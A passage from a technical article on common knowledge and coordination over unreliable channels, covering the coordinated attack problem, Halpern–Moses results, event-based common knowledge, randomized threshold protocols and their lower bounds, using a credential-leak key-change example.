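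No matter where a decision rule mapped an edge of the ring, it would therefore need common knowledge that the agents on the ring do not have. Deciding adds no knowledge, so agents have to acquire what a task requires by communicating. The argument works for any connected complex, and so for any number of rounds.

In *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents*, Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem to distributed knowledge and to complexes in which some agents have stopped. They use common knowledge to prove that consensus is impossible because another proof, which uses three nested "knows" operators, works for one round but does not generalise well to several.

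### Why acting at the same moment requires common knowledge

A and B must agree on a key and also change keys at the same moment. Common knowledge has a similar requirement. Suppose p is not common knowledge at one moment but is at the next. If any member of the group had the same history at both moments, that member's knowledge would not have changed, and p would have been common knowledge already. So everyone in the group must observe something new at the moment p becomes common knowledge.

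Halpern and Moses also proved that simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Let ψ be the fact that A and B are both changing keys. Assume that their protocol is deterministic, so a system's history, including its clock readings, determines what it does. Assume also that it is correct, so neither system ever changes keys alone.

Suppose ψ holds, meaning that both A and B are changing keys now. In every state that A cannot distinguish from this one, A has the same history and so is also changing keys. B must be changing keys there too, because the protocol is correct. A therefore knows ψ, and by the same reasoning so does B. So ψ → Eψ holds in every state, and the induction rule gives ψ → Cψ, which means that whenever A and B change keys together, this is common knowledge between them.

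Finally, assume that A and B keep the old key if no message arrives. Then ψ is false in the silent run, so it cannot be common knowledge there. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in any other run either, so A and B never change keys. In the original story, the only correct protocols are those in which neither general ever attacks.

The acknowledgement path gives the same result if D and A must change keys together. At a0, A has received nothing, so it keeps the old key. When D is at d1, A may be at a0, so D must also keep the old key. When A is at a1, D may be at d1, so A must keep it there too. The same reasoning applies to every later state, so no number of acknowledgements makes it safe to change keys.

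The muddy children needed only a finite level of shared knowledge to work out that they were muddy, but the generals can reach any finite level and still cannot attack. Halpern and Moses use this contrast to refute the suggestion that some finite level is enough for every action for which common knowledge is enough. The proof that the generals cannot attack assumes a deterministic protocol and a guarantee that neither attacks alone. If messages are likely enough to arrive, a protocol can allow an attack while making it unlikely, though not impossible, that one general attacks alone.

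### What the theorem allows

The silent run has the same clock readings as the original, so agents can still gain common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If A and B share a perfect clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. They could change keys together at five every day, whether or not there is a leak, but they cannot make a simultaneous change depend on the notice.

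Messages cannot destroy common knowledge either, because the theorem holds in both directions. For example, D, A and B have common knowledge from the start that D never sends a notice without a leak, and they keep it whichever messages the channel loses. Halpern and Moses show that if a walk leads from every later moment of a run back to the run's start, the agents can neither gain nor lose common knowledge during that run. They credit Chandy and Misra with an earlier proof for fully asynchronous systems where messages may never arrive.

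The theorem allows D and A to reach any finite level as long as messages keep arriving. After a hundred deliveries on the acknowledgement path, they are at level 100. The proof uses only NG2, so it also applies when every message is sure to arrive but may take arbitrarily long.

### Could a transaction replace the messages?

Borrill (2026) makes the most direct recent challenge in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*. Borrill accepts the theorem but argues that it applies only to systems that communicate by one-way messages, which can be lost in transit. Borrill's alternative is a two-sided transaction that either completes for both ends or fails for both and leaves them as they were. A completed transaction would then amount to common knowledge of what the two ends exchanged, and the regress of acknowledgements would never start. The idea draws on physics, particularly Wheeler and Feynman's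 theory that a source does not emit radiation until something absorbs it.

If such transactions exist, the conclusion follows. Suppose D passes p to A in one. The complex then has three edges: d0a0 for no leak, d1a0 for a leak and a failed transaction, and d2a1 for a completed transaction, where D has confirmation and A has the notice. The edge d2a1 shares no vertex with the other two, so it forms a separate piece. p is true throughout that piece, so it is common knowledge there. The transaction has removed the edge d1a1, where A has the notice but D has no confirmation.

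That edge is hard to remove on a lossy link. Borrill points to Open Atomic Ethernet, a network protocol under development within the Open Compute Project. According to *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (2026), this protocol creates common knowledge through a reversible exchange of four messages, even though no single message is guaranteed to arrive.

If each of the four messages can be lost independently, the proof by removing the last message applies here too. Say D sends the first message and A the fourth. A receives nothing after that, so it must decide whether to commit without knowing whether its last message arrived. If A commits and D needs the fourth message to commit, losing that message leaves the transaction half complete. If D would commit without it, the fourth message was unnecessary, and the same problem arises with the third. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part II* (2026)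 describes a rule that neither end commits without round-trip confirmation, but the confirmation has to cross the same lossy link.

Other accounts of the protocol include common knowledge in its definition. *Link Wars* (2026) states that both ends reach a definite outcome within a bounded time and know it because the structure of the rounds guarantees common knowledge. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (Borrill, 2026) calls a link "bisynchronous" when it settles every exchange in bounded time and gives both ends common knowledge of the outcome. A bisynchronous link would by definition give D and A common knowledge, but the dispute is over whether a lossy link can be bisynchronous.

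Sending data both ways at once, as Open Atomic Ethernet does, is not enough to produce common knowledge. Noise might corrupt what reaches D while A reads its part correctly. A would then have the same local state whether or not D had received anything, and this uncertainty can keep the complex connected. The argument holds whichever way the information travels.

Borrill also cites Herlihy's work on shared memory, which shows that some two-sided operations exist. If no process may wait for another, even two processes that can only read and write cannot be sure of reaching consensus. Any number can if they also have an operation that swaps the contents of two memory locations in one indivisible step. Inside a computer, the hardware makes the swap indivisible. D and A have separate memories, so their designers would have to build an indivisible swap out of signals on the link between them.

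*The Bilateral Efficiency of Ethernet* (2026), which defends a version of the same proposal, accepts that a single link cannot do this. If the link fails during an exchange, the sender cannot tell whether the other end committed. Waiting doesn't help, because a timeout "merely converts 'I don't know' into 'I gave up.'" The paper suggests letting a fact held at one end settle the outcome, and having a neighbour connected to both ends deliver that outcome by another route. An end may still have to wait indefinitely if the party that closes the transaction fails before delivering the outcome, or if a break in the network cuts the two ends off from every common neighbour.

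Waiting may be safe for a database, but a waiting agent does not know the outcome. If a break can happen at any time without the other end finding out, NG2 holds again and the theorem applies. Extra routes make such a break less likely, but to give D and A common knowledge, the designers would have to make it impossible. The channel would then no longer be lossy in the sense the theorem requires.

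## The case for a definition without simultaneity

Under the definition used so far, the members of a group must all gain common knowledge at the same moment. This is impossible even on many channels that never lose a message, so some researchers blame the definition. If they are right, D and A might be able to share something just as useful without both gaining it at once.

### A notice that always arrives

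Suppose, ignoring B, that D's notice always reaches A after either one or two seconds. The notice does not include the time D sent it, so A cannot tell how long it took. Suppose it took two seconds.

Two seconds after sending, D knows that A has the notice, because no delivery takes longer, and so D knows that A knows p. But A has only just received the notice and, as far as A can tell, it took one second, in which case D would still be unsure whether it had arrived. So A does not know that D knows that A knows p. At three seconds A does know this, because D must have sent the notice at least two seconds ago. D can work out that A knows it, but A can't be sure that D has done so, because if the notice took one second, D sent it only two seconds ago. At four seconds A can be sure, but a deeper doubt remains.

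From one second after sending, the complex is a path through these local states:

D found no leak — A has nothing — D sent 1 s ago — A received just now — D sent 2 s ago — A received 1 s ago — D sent 3 s ago — …

This path has the same shape as the acknowledgement path, except that D and A move along it by waiting. After s seconds they are at level 2s − 1 if the notice took one second and level 2s − 2 if it took two, so after ten seconds they are at level 19 or 18. They never reach common knowledge. If the delay were uncertain by a millisecond instead of a second, the level would rise a thousand times faster but would still always be finite.

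Halpern and Moses discovered this effect and gave two ways to avoid it. If every delivery took exactly one second, p would become common knowledge one second after D sent the notice. If D and A shared a perfect clock and D wrote the sending time in the notice, p would become common knowledge once the longest possible delay had passed. Real machines have neither exact delays nor perfect clocks. Halpern and Moses proved that when start times and delivery times are even slightly uncertain, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it was common knowledge from the start. This applies to people too, since the muddy children do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

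Economists call this result the Halpern–Moses paradox. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) points out that it would prevent anything people say in a video meeting from ever becoming common knowledge among them. The paper also proves that replies do not help. D and A can measure how long a round trip takes, but not how long each direction takes. Suppose the round trip takes three seconds. In one run, messages to A take one second and replies take two. In a second run, those delays are swapped and A starts one second later. D sees no difference between the runs, and A goes through the same local states in both, but one second later in the second. A walk therefore leads from each moment of the first run to the moment one second later, so if p is not common knowledge at one moment, it is not common knowledge a second later.

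### Knowledge at each agent's own event

Gonczarowski and Moses replace the shared moment with an event for each agent. An event is local to an agent if the agent always knows when it is happening. D's event could be sending the notice, and A's could be receiving it. For an agent i with local event ψ_i, they define

K_{i@ψ_i} φ = ◇ψ_i ∧ □(ψ_i → K_i φ),

where ◇ means "at some time in this run" and □ means "at every time in this run". In words, i's event happens during the run, and whenever it does, i knows φ. Let E_@ φ mean that this holds for every agent. The new common knowledge, C_@ φ, means that E_@ φ holds, E_@ E_@ φ holds, and so on without end. In the example, D as it sends knows that A as it receives knows that D as it sends knows, to any depth, that p.

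C_@ φ is true or false of a whole run. At its own event, each agent knows that C_@ φ holds. When nobody's knowledge changes over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

The new definition has its own induction rule. If φ → E_@ φ holds in every run, then so does φ → C_@ φ. Let φ be "D sends the notice in this run". When D sends the notice, D knows φ. The notice always arrives, and when it does, A knows φ too. So φ implies E_@ φ, and by the rule it implies C_@ φ. Since D sends a notice only if there is a leak, D and A also have the new common knowledge of p. (This treats a leak as permanent, so that p cannot become false while the notice is on its way.)

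The regress disappears because the new definition compares runs only at the agents' own events. D's local state when it sends the notice is the same whether delivery will take one second or two, and so is A's local state when it receives the notice. In the complex, the endless path shrinks to a single edge between "D is sending" and "A is receiving". A run without a leak contains neither event, so no walk from that edge reaches such a run.

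The two events can be far apart in time. Gonczarowski and Moses accept as common knowledge the contents of a note that a pigeon takes seven to eight hours to carry. They even accept a letter in the second Back to the Future film that one character sends in 1885 and another receives in 1955, decades after the sender's death. Allowing such long delays gives up a lot. While the notice is travelling, D already has its part of the common knowledge, but A does not know p and is still using the stolen credential. D can therefore rely on A to know p only when A receives the notice.

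### What follows from the new definition

The new notion would be of little use without the consequences that make common knowledge worth having. One is Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then learn different things. If their updated probabilities for some fact are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, which no finite level of shared knowledge guarantees.

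Gonczarowski and Moses prove the same theorem for their definition. Suppose D and A each estimate the probability that the thief copied customer records on Monday, D at its event and A at its own, and each event happens at most once in a run. Take all the runs in which they have the new common knowledge that D's estimate is q_D and A's is q_A. At its event, D can tell whether the run is in this set, so the set consists of whole groups of runs that D cannot tell apart. D's estimate is q_D in every group, so the probability across the whole set is q_D. The same argument for A shows that this probability is q_A, so q_D and q_A must be equal. The theorem requires a fact that does not change during the run. If D gives its probability for "it is raining today" on Monday and A gives one on Tuesday, the two can differ without any disagreement because they are about different days.

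D and A can also reach this point by exchanging messages. Suppose every message includes its sender's clock reading and the last reading the sender received, and there are finitely many possible starting conditions. Then after a finite time, D and A have common knowledge, in the new sense, of the contents of all later messages. If those messages state their current estimates, the estimates end up equal despite the uncertain delays.

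The other consequence is that parties can prepare for joint action at a deadline without first having ordinary common knowledge. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one hour or two. Neither general has an accurate clock. Ordinary common knowledge does not arise before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. But the first general can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives. They still attack together because they both see the sun go down. Similarly, A and B could change keys together at midnight if they shared a clock and D's notices were certain to reach both of them earlier that evening.

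Gonczarowski and Moses generalise this to a family of games that last 100 periods. One player must commit to the attack by period 49 and the other by period 99. A successful attack earns each player 1, no attack earns 0, and a failed attack is infinitely bad. Suppose the players pass on everything they learn, and each commits as soon as they have their part of the new common knowledge that conditions are good and that both commitments fall before the deadlines. This is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by deviating alone, and no other strategy that avoids failed attacks does better. In one of the games, messages from the first player take 50 or 51 periods to arrive, so that player has to commit before the other knows whether conditions are good, and can do so safely.

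This result depends on the penalty being infinite. With a finite penalty, the players can accept some risk, and the corresponding result uses a probabilistic version of common knowledge.

### The older variants

Halpern and Moses had already proposed three weaker kinds of common knowledge. Each replaces "everyone knows" in the fixed-point axiom with a weaker condition E\*, so the axiom becomes C\* φ ↔ E\*(φ ∧ C\* φ). As before, C\* φ is the solution that holds in the most states.

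| Kind | What E\* φ means | Joint action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bounded | Everyone knows φ at some point in one short interval around the present | All act within that interval |
| Eventual | Everyone knows φ at some time in the run | All act sooner or later |
| Timestamped | Everyone knows φ when their own clock reads T | Each acts when its own clock reads T |

The notice that takes one or two seconds to arrive can produce eventual, time-bounded and timestamped common knowledge. One second after D sends it, p is time-bounded common knowledge with an interval of one second, and therefore also eventual common knowledge. Suppose the two clocks differ by at most a second, and D writes in the notice that it was sent at 12:00:00 on D's clock. A must have the notice by the time either clock reads 12:00:03, so p is timestamped common knowledge for that reading. If the clocks agreed perfectly,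 this would be the same as ordinary common knowledge at that moment. Timestamped common knowledge is the closest of the three to the new definition, with "my clock reads T" as each agent's event.

Halpern and Moses also consider letting agents act as if they had ordinary common knowledge, which is safe if nothing they ever observe could contradict the assumption. D would treat p as common knowledge on sending the notice, and would be wrong for up to two seconds. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times and briefly hold inconsistent histories. Gonczarowski and Moses object that it is unclear how widely agents can act on such an assumption, and they prefer a definition under which the claim of common knowledge is true.

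### Why loss is a different obstacle

Two events co-occur if in every run either both happen, possibly at different times, or neither does. Suppose D's event or A's event guarantees that φ is true. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that each event then always brings common knowledge of φ, in the new sense, if and only if the two events co-occur. If the notice is certain to arrive, sending and receiving it co-occur, however long delivery takes. If the channel may lose the notice, they don't co-occur, because in some run D sends it and A never receives it.

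Suppose D sends the notice over a lossy channel and it arrives. D knew p when sending the notice and A knows p on receiving it, so E_@ p holds. But when D sends the notice, D cannot rule out the run in which A receives nothing, so E_@ E_@ p fails. The new definition therefore puts D and A at level 1, as the old one did.

Choosing different events does not help if the channel can lose any message. Suppose D and A had a pair of events that co-occurred and never happened when all messages were lost. They could each change keys at their own event, and neither would change unless the other also did at some time. Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol can achieve this, even if the two changes can be any length of time apart.

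This follows from a theorem about their weaker variants. If a fact is never time-bounded or eventual common knowledge in the silent run, where no message arrives, it never becomes so in any run with the same starting states and clock readings. This also rules out timestamped common knowledge if every clock reads T at some time, because it then implies eventual common knowledge. Even if D and A follow the acknowledgement path forever and every message arrives, p is still not eventual common knowledge.

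However, messages need to be reliable in only one direction. In another of Gonczarowski and Moses's games, the first player's message may never arrive, but the second player's reply always does. The second player receives the message in time if and only if the first player receives the reply, so these events co-occur, and each player can safely commit when theirs happens. If D's notices could be lost but A's replies could not, D and A could likewise have the new common knowledge of p whenever a notice got through.

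Friedenberg and Halpern's action-stamped common belief (2023), which Gonczarowski and Moses discuss, weakens the definition further. It requires only that each agent, if and when it acts, believes that the other, if and when it acts, believes the fact, and so on. Lost messages do not prevent this, because a system that never receives the notice never has to act. For the same reason, D cannot infer from it that A will act.

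A lost message can also create a form of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe two machines with synchronised clocks that exchange an "OK" at every tick for as long as all earlier ones have arrived on time. If one goes missing, the machine that misses it stops sending, and by the next tick the other knows that something has failed. The failure is therefore time-bounded common knowledge with an interval of one tick. A developer could use this to signal a leak. Suppose D stops sending its hourly "OK" to A when it finds a leak, and each of them changes keys after missing or withholding an "OK". They then always change keys within an hour of each other. This is consistent with the theorem because they also change keys when no message arrives. However, every lost message makes them change keys, even when there is no leak.

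### What resending can achieve

D can keep sending the notice until A acknowledges it. If the channel is fair, meaning that it cannot lose every copy of a message that D keeps resending, then A will eventually receive the notice. D's first sending and A's first receipt now co-occur, so D and A have the new common knowledge of p. They also have eventual common knowledge. D can eventually stop resending, because A acknowledges each copy and the channel cannot lose every acknowledgement.

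Fairness does not guarantee delivery by any deadline. The channel could lose every copy that D sends before midnight, so "D sends the notice" does not co-occur with "A receives it by midnight". Halpern and Moses proved that messages with no limit on their delivery time cannot produce time-bounded common knowledge. Such messages also cannot produce timestamped common knowledge if the clocks stay within a fixed distance of each other. When a key is stolen, the deadline may matter most, since a thief can empty the database while D is still resending the notice.

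| Common knowledge of p | Arrives after one or two seconds | Certain to arrive, no time limit | May never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no |
| Time-bounded | yes | no | no |
| Timestamped | yes | no | no |
| Eventual | yes | yes | no |
| At each agent's own event | yes | yes | no |

The table assumes slightly inaccurate clocks and a channel that treats both directions alike.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

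Aumann's theorem is also the starting point for *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), a mathematical analysis of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The paper treats this alignment problem as one of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has a finite set of possible states and a function f that scores each state between 0 and 1. In the running example, f might be the harm of continuing to use the credential. The agents have different information and, unlike in Aumann's theorem, may start from different priors. They announce the scores they expect, and each listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. They agree when, on each task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

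Let W be the number of states in the largest task. Nayebi proves that the agents can always agree after a number of messages of order

MN²W + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers finding a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, every N or so messages let at least one of them rule out something new, and after about NW such steps a common prior must exist. The second term covers reaching agreement from there. An earlier result of Aaronson's shows that two agents who share a prior from the start need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however large W is. Without a shared prior, W can dominate the message count, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

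Nayebi states that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), argues for this bound with a problem in which agents estimate the sum of their private numbers. It shows that every pair needs about log(1/ε) bits and sums this over all pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. The agents could send their numbers to a single hub and get the total back, using on the order of N log(N/ε) bits per task. So that example does not support the factor N², though the bound for two agents stands.

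The guarantees get far worse for agents with limited computing power, which have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. Even for two agents with a common prior and loose tolerances, the upper limit on the number of steps one protocol needs exceeds the number of atoms in the universe if their exchange has to look like one between ideal reasoners. Nayebi also proves that the minimum number of samples protocols of this type need grows exponentially with W when a state that matters is rare enough.

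All these results assume that messages arrive. Nayebi describes the main setting as having "ideal message delivery" and assumes it is common knowledge which states each agent can tell apart. The 2025 version justifies the second assumption by supposing that the agents know this about each other at the start and then update on messages they all receive. If the channel lost D's announcement to A, D would wrongly assume that A had ruled out some states, and would misread A's next announcement. The analysis of limited agents includes noise, but the noise only shifts the number in a message that still arrives.

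Nayebi argues that a task that is hard under ideal conditions can only be harder in practice. This argument extends the lower bounds to lossy channels, but not the guarantees of agreement. On a fair channel, two agents could keep their announcements in order by taking turns and resending each one until the other agent's next announcement arrived. Nayebi's upper bound would then limit the number of different announcements, but not how many times each was sent or how long the exchange took.

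## The case for finitely many levels and a small chance of disagreement

Weakening the definition of common knowledge does not help when D's notice may never arrive. A developer could give up certainty instead. If the key change depends on the notice, no protocol can rule out that only some of the agents change, but a protocol may make such a split rare. On this view, the developer should ask how many levels of shared knowledge the channel gives in the time available, and how often joint action will then fail. Both questions have precise answers for agents that follow a fixed protocol. (Whether agents with their own goals would act on finitely many levels is a separate matter.)

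### Counting levels round by round

The computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch set up the problem in 1992. In the example, their setup has D, A and B exchange messages for R rounds, after which each either changes keys or keeps the old one. For D, changing means making the database refuse the old key. Each agent starts with an input of 0 or 1. D's input is 1 if it has found a leak, and A and B each have an input of 1 if they are ready to change. In every round, each agent sends everything it knows to the other two.

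If any input is 0, nobody may change keys. If every input is 1 and every message arrives, everyone must change them. In all other cases the agents may do either, but the probability that some change keys and others don't must be at most ε. This limit must hold even when an adversary, an imagined opponent, sets the inputs and decides in advance which messages arrive.

Varghese and Lynch track the agents' progress with a number they call the information level. Every agent starts at level 0. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through another agent. It reaches level 2 when it has heard that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. To find its level, an agent takes the highest level it knows each other agent has reached and adds one to the lowest of these.

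| After round | Levels of D, A and B if every message arrives | Levels of D, A and B if only D's first message to B is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |

With full delivery, everyone gains a level per round. In the last column, D's round 1 message to B is lost, so B stays at level 0. In round 2, B hears that D and A had both reached level 1, so it jumps to level 2. D and A hear that B was still at level 0, so they stay at level 1. In round 3, D and A each hear that the other had reached only level 1, so they move up to level 2. B hears the same about both of them and stays at level 2. The group ends round 3 one level lower than it would have with full delivery.

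Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, prove that these levels measure knowledge exactly. Let φ be a statement of what all the inputs are. For any n of at least 1, agent i is at level n exactly when

K_i E^(n−1) φ ∧ ¬K_i E^n φ.

Agent i knows that level-(n − 1) shared knowledge of the inputs holds, but does not know that level n holds. An agent at level 1 has heard from everyone, so it knows the inputs. An agent at level 2 also knows that all the others know the inputs, so it knows E φ. It knows no more than this because it last heard from some agent when that agent was at level 1. For all it can tell, every later message to that agent was lost.

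E^n φ means that every agent knows E^(n−1) φ, so it holds exactly when every agent is at level n or higher. After round 2 in the last column, B knows E φ, but the group does not have E^2 φ because D and A are still at level 1.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum make an off-by-one error when they apply their theorem. They write that E^R φ puts every agent at level R − 1 or higher and that this can happen only if every message arrives. By the theorem, E^R φ puts every agent at level R, which does require every message to arrive. But all agents can reach level R − 1 even if a message is lost, as in the last column, where all three finish at level 2 after three rounds. The error does not affect the theorem or the bounds on disagreement.

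### A protocol with a secret threshold

If the agents changed keys whenever they reached some fixed level, the adversary could arrange the losses so that one agent reached it and another just missed it. Varghese and Lynch prevent this by making the required level random. Before the first round, D picks a whole number T from 1 to R uniformly at random. D includes T in all its messages, and the other agents pass it on. (Varghese and Lynch call T the key, but in this example "key" already refers to what the agents change.) After round R, an agent changes keys if it knows T, its level is at least T, and it knows that every input is 1.

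An agent at level n knows that all the others have reached at least level n − 1, and levels never go down. The final levels of any two agents therefore differ by at most one, so everyone is at some level m or at m + 1. If all the inputs are 1, everyone changes keys when T is at most m and nobody does when T is more than m + 1, so the group can split only if T is exactly m + 1. The levels depend only on which messages arrived, which the adversary decided without seeing T, so the probability of a split is at most 1/R. If any input is 0, nobody changes keys, because an agent at level 1 or higher knows all the inputs.

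Here is what happens over three rounds when every input is 1:

| Messages lost | Final levels of D, A and B | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 3, 3 | all change | all change | all change |
| D's first to B | 2, 2, 2 | all change | all change | nobody changes |
| D's last to B | 3, 3, 2 | all change | all change | D and A change, B does not |
| all | 0, 0, 0 | nobody changes | nobody changes | nobody changes |

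Lehnherr and Rajsbaum restate the decision rule in terms of knowledge. An agent changes keys if it knows T and knows that the group has level-(T − 1) shared knowledge that every input is 1. D's draw therefore determines how many levels of knowledge an agent needs before it changes keys.

The protocol does not guarantee that the agents act. If R is 100 and the adversary stops all messages after round 40, everyone finishes at level 40. They all change keys with probability 0.4, and otherwise they all keep using the stolen key. The adversary can make inaction as likely as it wants, though it cannot make a split likely.

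The guarantee against splits depends on keeping T secret. Suppose the adversary reads the messages and learns that T is 2. It lets every message through in round 1, delivers only A's incoming messages in round 2 and blocks everything after that. A reaches level 2 while D and B stay at level 1, so A is certain to change keys alone. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) allows for an adversary that sees where messages are going but not what they contain. Encryption could limit a real attacker in the same way, unless the attacker has stolen the key that protects the messages.

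### Why no protocol can do better

A risk of 1/R falls slowly as the number of rounds, R, grows. The agents need 100 rounds to reduce it to 1% and a million rounds to reduce it to one in a million, which would take more than eleven days at one round per second. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no other protocol can improve on this.

The proof uses a chain of executions, each of which some agent cannot distinguish from the next. An agent that cannot distinguish two executions has the same probability of changing keys in both. Within a single execution, two agents' probabilities of changing keys can differ by at most ε, or they would split too often. Suppose that every input is 1 and leave B aside. For three rounds, the chain is as follows:

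| Messages that arrive | Probability that D changes | Probability that A changes |
|---|---|---|
| D's in round 1 | 0 | at most ε |
| all in round 1 | | at most ε |
| all in round 1, A's in round 2 | at most 2ε | at most ε |
| all in rounds 1 and 2 | at most 2ε | |
| all in rounds 1 and 2, D's in round 3 | at most 2ε | at most 3ε |
| all in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, D has heard nothing and cannot rule out that A's input is 0, in which case nobody may change keys, so D never does. A therefore changes keys with probability at most ε. A cannot distinguish the first row from the second or the second from the third, so its probability is the same in all three. In the third row, D has heard more than A, and D's probability can be at most ε higher than A's. The bound keeps rising by ε, alternating between A and D, until the fifth row, where A has received everything and changes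 keys with probability at most 3ε. A cannot distinguish this row from the last, where it must change keys. So 3ε is at least 1, and the same argument for R rounds gives ε ≥ 1/R.

B makes no difference, even though it could relay messages, because no messages arrive after the round in which one agent misses something. Nobody can therefore pass on what happened in that round.

The previous bound was 1/(R + 1). Aspnes proves it by showing that an agent at level n changes keys with probability at most ε(n + 1). This allows an agent at level 0 to change with probability ε, but such an agent has not heard from someone whose input may be 0, so it must never change. Starting the proof from a probability of 0 instead of ε gives εn at level n, and therefore a bound of 1/R. The improvement depends on the rule that a single input of 0 forbids the change. If the change were forbidden only when every input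 was 0, the proof would need an extra step at the start and would give 1/(R + 1).

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's chain shows that, for any protocol, the adversary can choose at least one pattern of message losses that makes the agents disagree with probability at least 1/R. They word their theorem as if this worst-case bound held in every execution, but it cannot, because the agents never disagree when every message arrives.

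The adversary is much weaker if it must follow the immediate snapshot pattern, where at most one of the two messages between a pair of agents is lost in each round. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the risk is then at least c/3^R for some constant c. The chain is longer because each round replaces every edge of the complex with three.

For D and A alone, the constant follows from the path. The path has 3^R edges, and the agent at each end has heard nothing and must keep the old key. On the middle edge every message has arrived, so both agents must change. Getting from an end to the middle edge takes (3^R − 1)/2 steps, and the probability of changing keys can rise by at most ε with each step, so ε is at least 2/(3^R − 1). D and A can achieve this bound exactly if D draws T from 1 to (3^R − 1)/2 and each agent compares T with its distance from the nearer end of the path. Five rounds then reduce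 the risk to 1 in 121, whereas they would need 121 rounds against an unrestricted adversary.

### What changes when losses are random

An adversary is the right model for an attacker who controls the network, but ordinary faults are not chosen to do the most harm. Suppose the channel loses each message independently with probability 0.1. D sends six copies of the notice to A and six to B, and each system changes keys at a set time if it has received at least one copy. The chance that A receives none is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of the two systems misses the notice is just under two in a million.

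This is consistent with the lower bound. An adversary could guarantee disagreement by delivering A's copies and blocking B's. The random channel produces the same pattern about once in a million attempts.

The low risk also doesn't come from deep shared knowledge. With no replies, the group never gets past level 1, however many copies of the notice arrive. A does not know that B has the notice, but it can be 99.9999% sure. On a random channel, the agents can therefore reduce the risk with extra copies instead of the extra levels they use against an adversary.

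They can also combine both kinds of protection. Suppose D, A and B run the threshold protocol for 100 rounds and send every message six times. Whichever messages are lost, they split with probability at most 1%, because T does not depend on the losses. If losses are independent, the chance that all six copies of at least one of the 600 messages go missing is at most 600 in a million. Multiplying the two bounds gives an overall risk of a split of at most six in a million.

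Correlated outages can ruin the figure for six copies. If B's connection is down with probability c for the whole time D is sending, B misses all six with probability

c + (1 − c) × 0.1^6.

An outage that happens one time in a thousand raises the risk from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Sending sixty copies instead of six would hardly reduce that risk, unless D spread them over a longer period than the outage lasts. If the outage is instead at D's end, neither system receives anything, so A and B still agree with each other, but both go on using the stolen key.

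The threshold protocol's limit of 1/R holds no matter how the losses are correlated, as long as they do not depend on T. So a developer can have a weak guarantee that assumes almost nothing about the network, or a strong one that is only as reliable as the evidence that losses are independent. Measuring the average loss rate does not provide that evidence, because a channel that loses a random tenth of its messages has the same average as one that is down a tenth of the time.

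There has been little research on coordination over channels with known probabilities. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) notes this gap for random delivery times. The paper studies Ordered Response, a task in which agents must act in a fixed order, and assumes that delivery times follow an exponential distribution. Agents who use this information can do significantly better than agents following a protocol that assumes nothing about timing.

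### The best that two agents can do on a random channel

*Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) finds the lowest possible risk for two agents when each message is lost independently with a known probability q. Each agent starts with 0 or 1 and finishes with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. If they start with the same value, they must keep it. Otherwise they try to minimise the expected gap between their final values.

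Suppose D and A are choosing between two replacement keys, and D prefers key 0 while A prefers key 1. An agent that hears nothing must keep its own preference, because the other may share it. Fraigniaud and colleagues give two rules for an agent that hears a different preference. Under the meeting-point rule, it chooses a key fixed in advance, such as key 0. Under the flip rule, it adopts the other agent's preference.

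| Messages that arrive | Probability | Meeting point at key 0 | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1 − q)² | agree | disagree |
| only D's | q(1 − q) | agree | agree |
| only A's | q(1 − q) | disagree | agree |
| neither | q² | disagree | disagree |

The meeting-point rule fails with probability q, and the flip rule fails with probability q² + (1 − q)². The flip rule succeeds whenever exactly one message gets through. If both messages arrive, the agents swap preferences and the rule fails, but this rarely happens on a bad channel. The flip rule is better when q is more than 1/2.

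The agents can repeat either rule, starting each round with the preference they ended the last one with. After r rounds the risk is

min(q, q² + (1 − q)²)^r,

and Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better. When q is 0.1, six rounds give a risk of one in a million, the same as sending six copies to one system. For two agents on a fairly reliable channel, then, no clever use of replies beats simply repeating the message. When q is 0.9, repetition over six rounds still fails 53% of the time, while the flip rule fails 30% of the time.

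The proof weights each edge of the complex by the probability of its outcome. With the starting preferences fixed, one round turns a single edge into a path of three edges. A fourth edge joins the ends of the path and represents the case where neither message arrives. The two ends represent the agents that have heard nothing, and one must choose 0 and the other 1.

Fraigniaud and colleagues show that two agents never do better by choosing fractions. For a fixed order of the final values, the expected gap is a linear function of them, so it is smallest at an extreme point, where every value is 0 or 1. A protocol therefore divides the vertices into a group that chooses 0 and a group that chooses 1. The agents disagree on exactly the edges between the groups, so the risk is the total weight of those edges.

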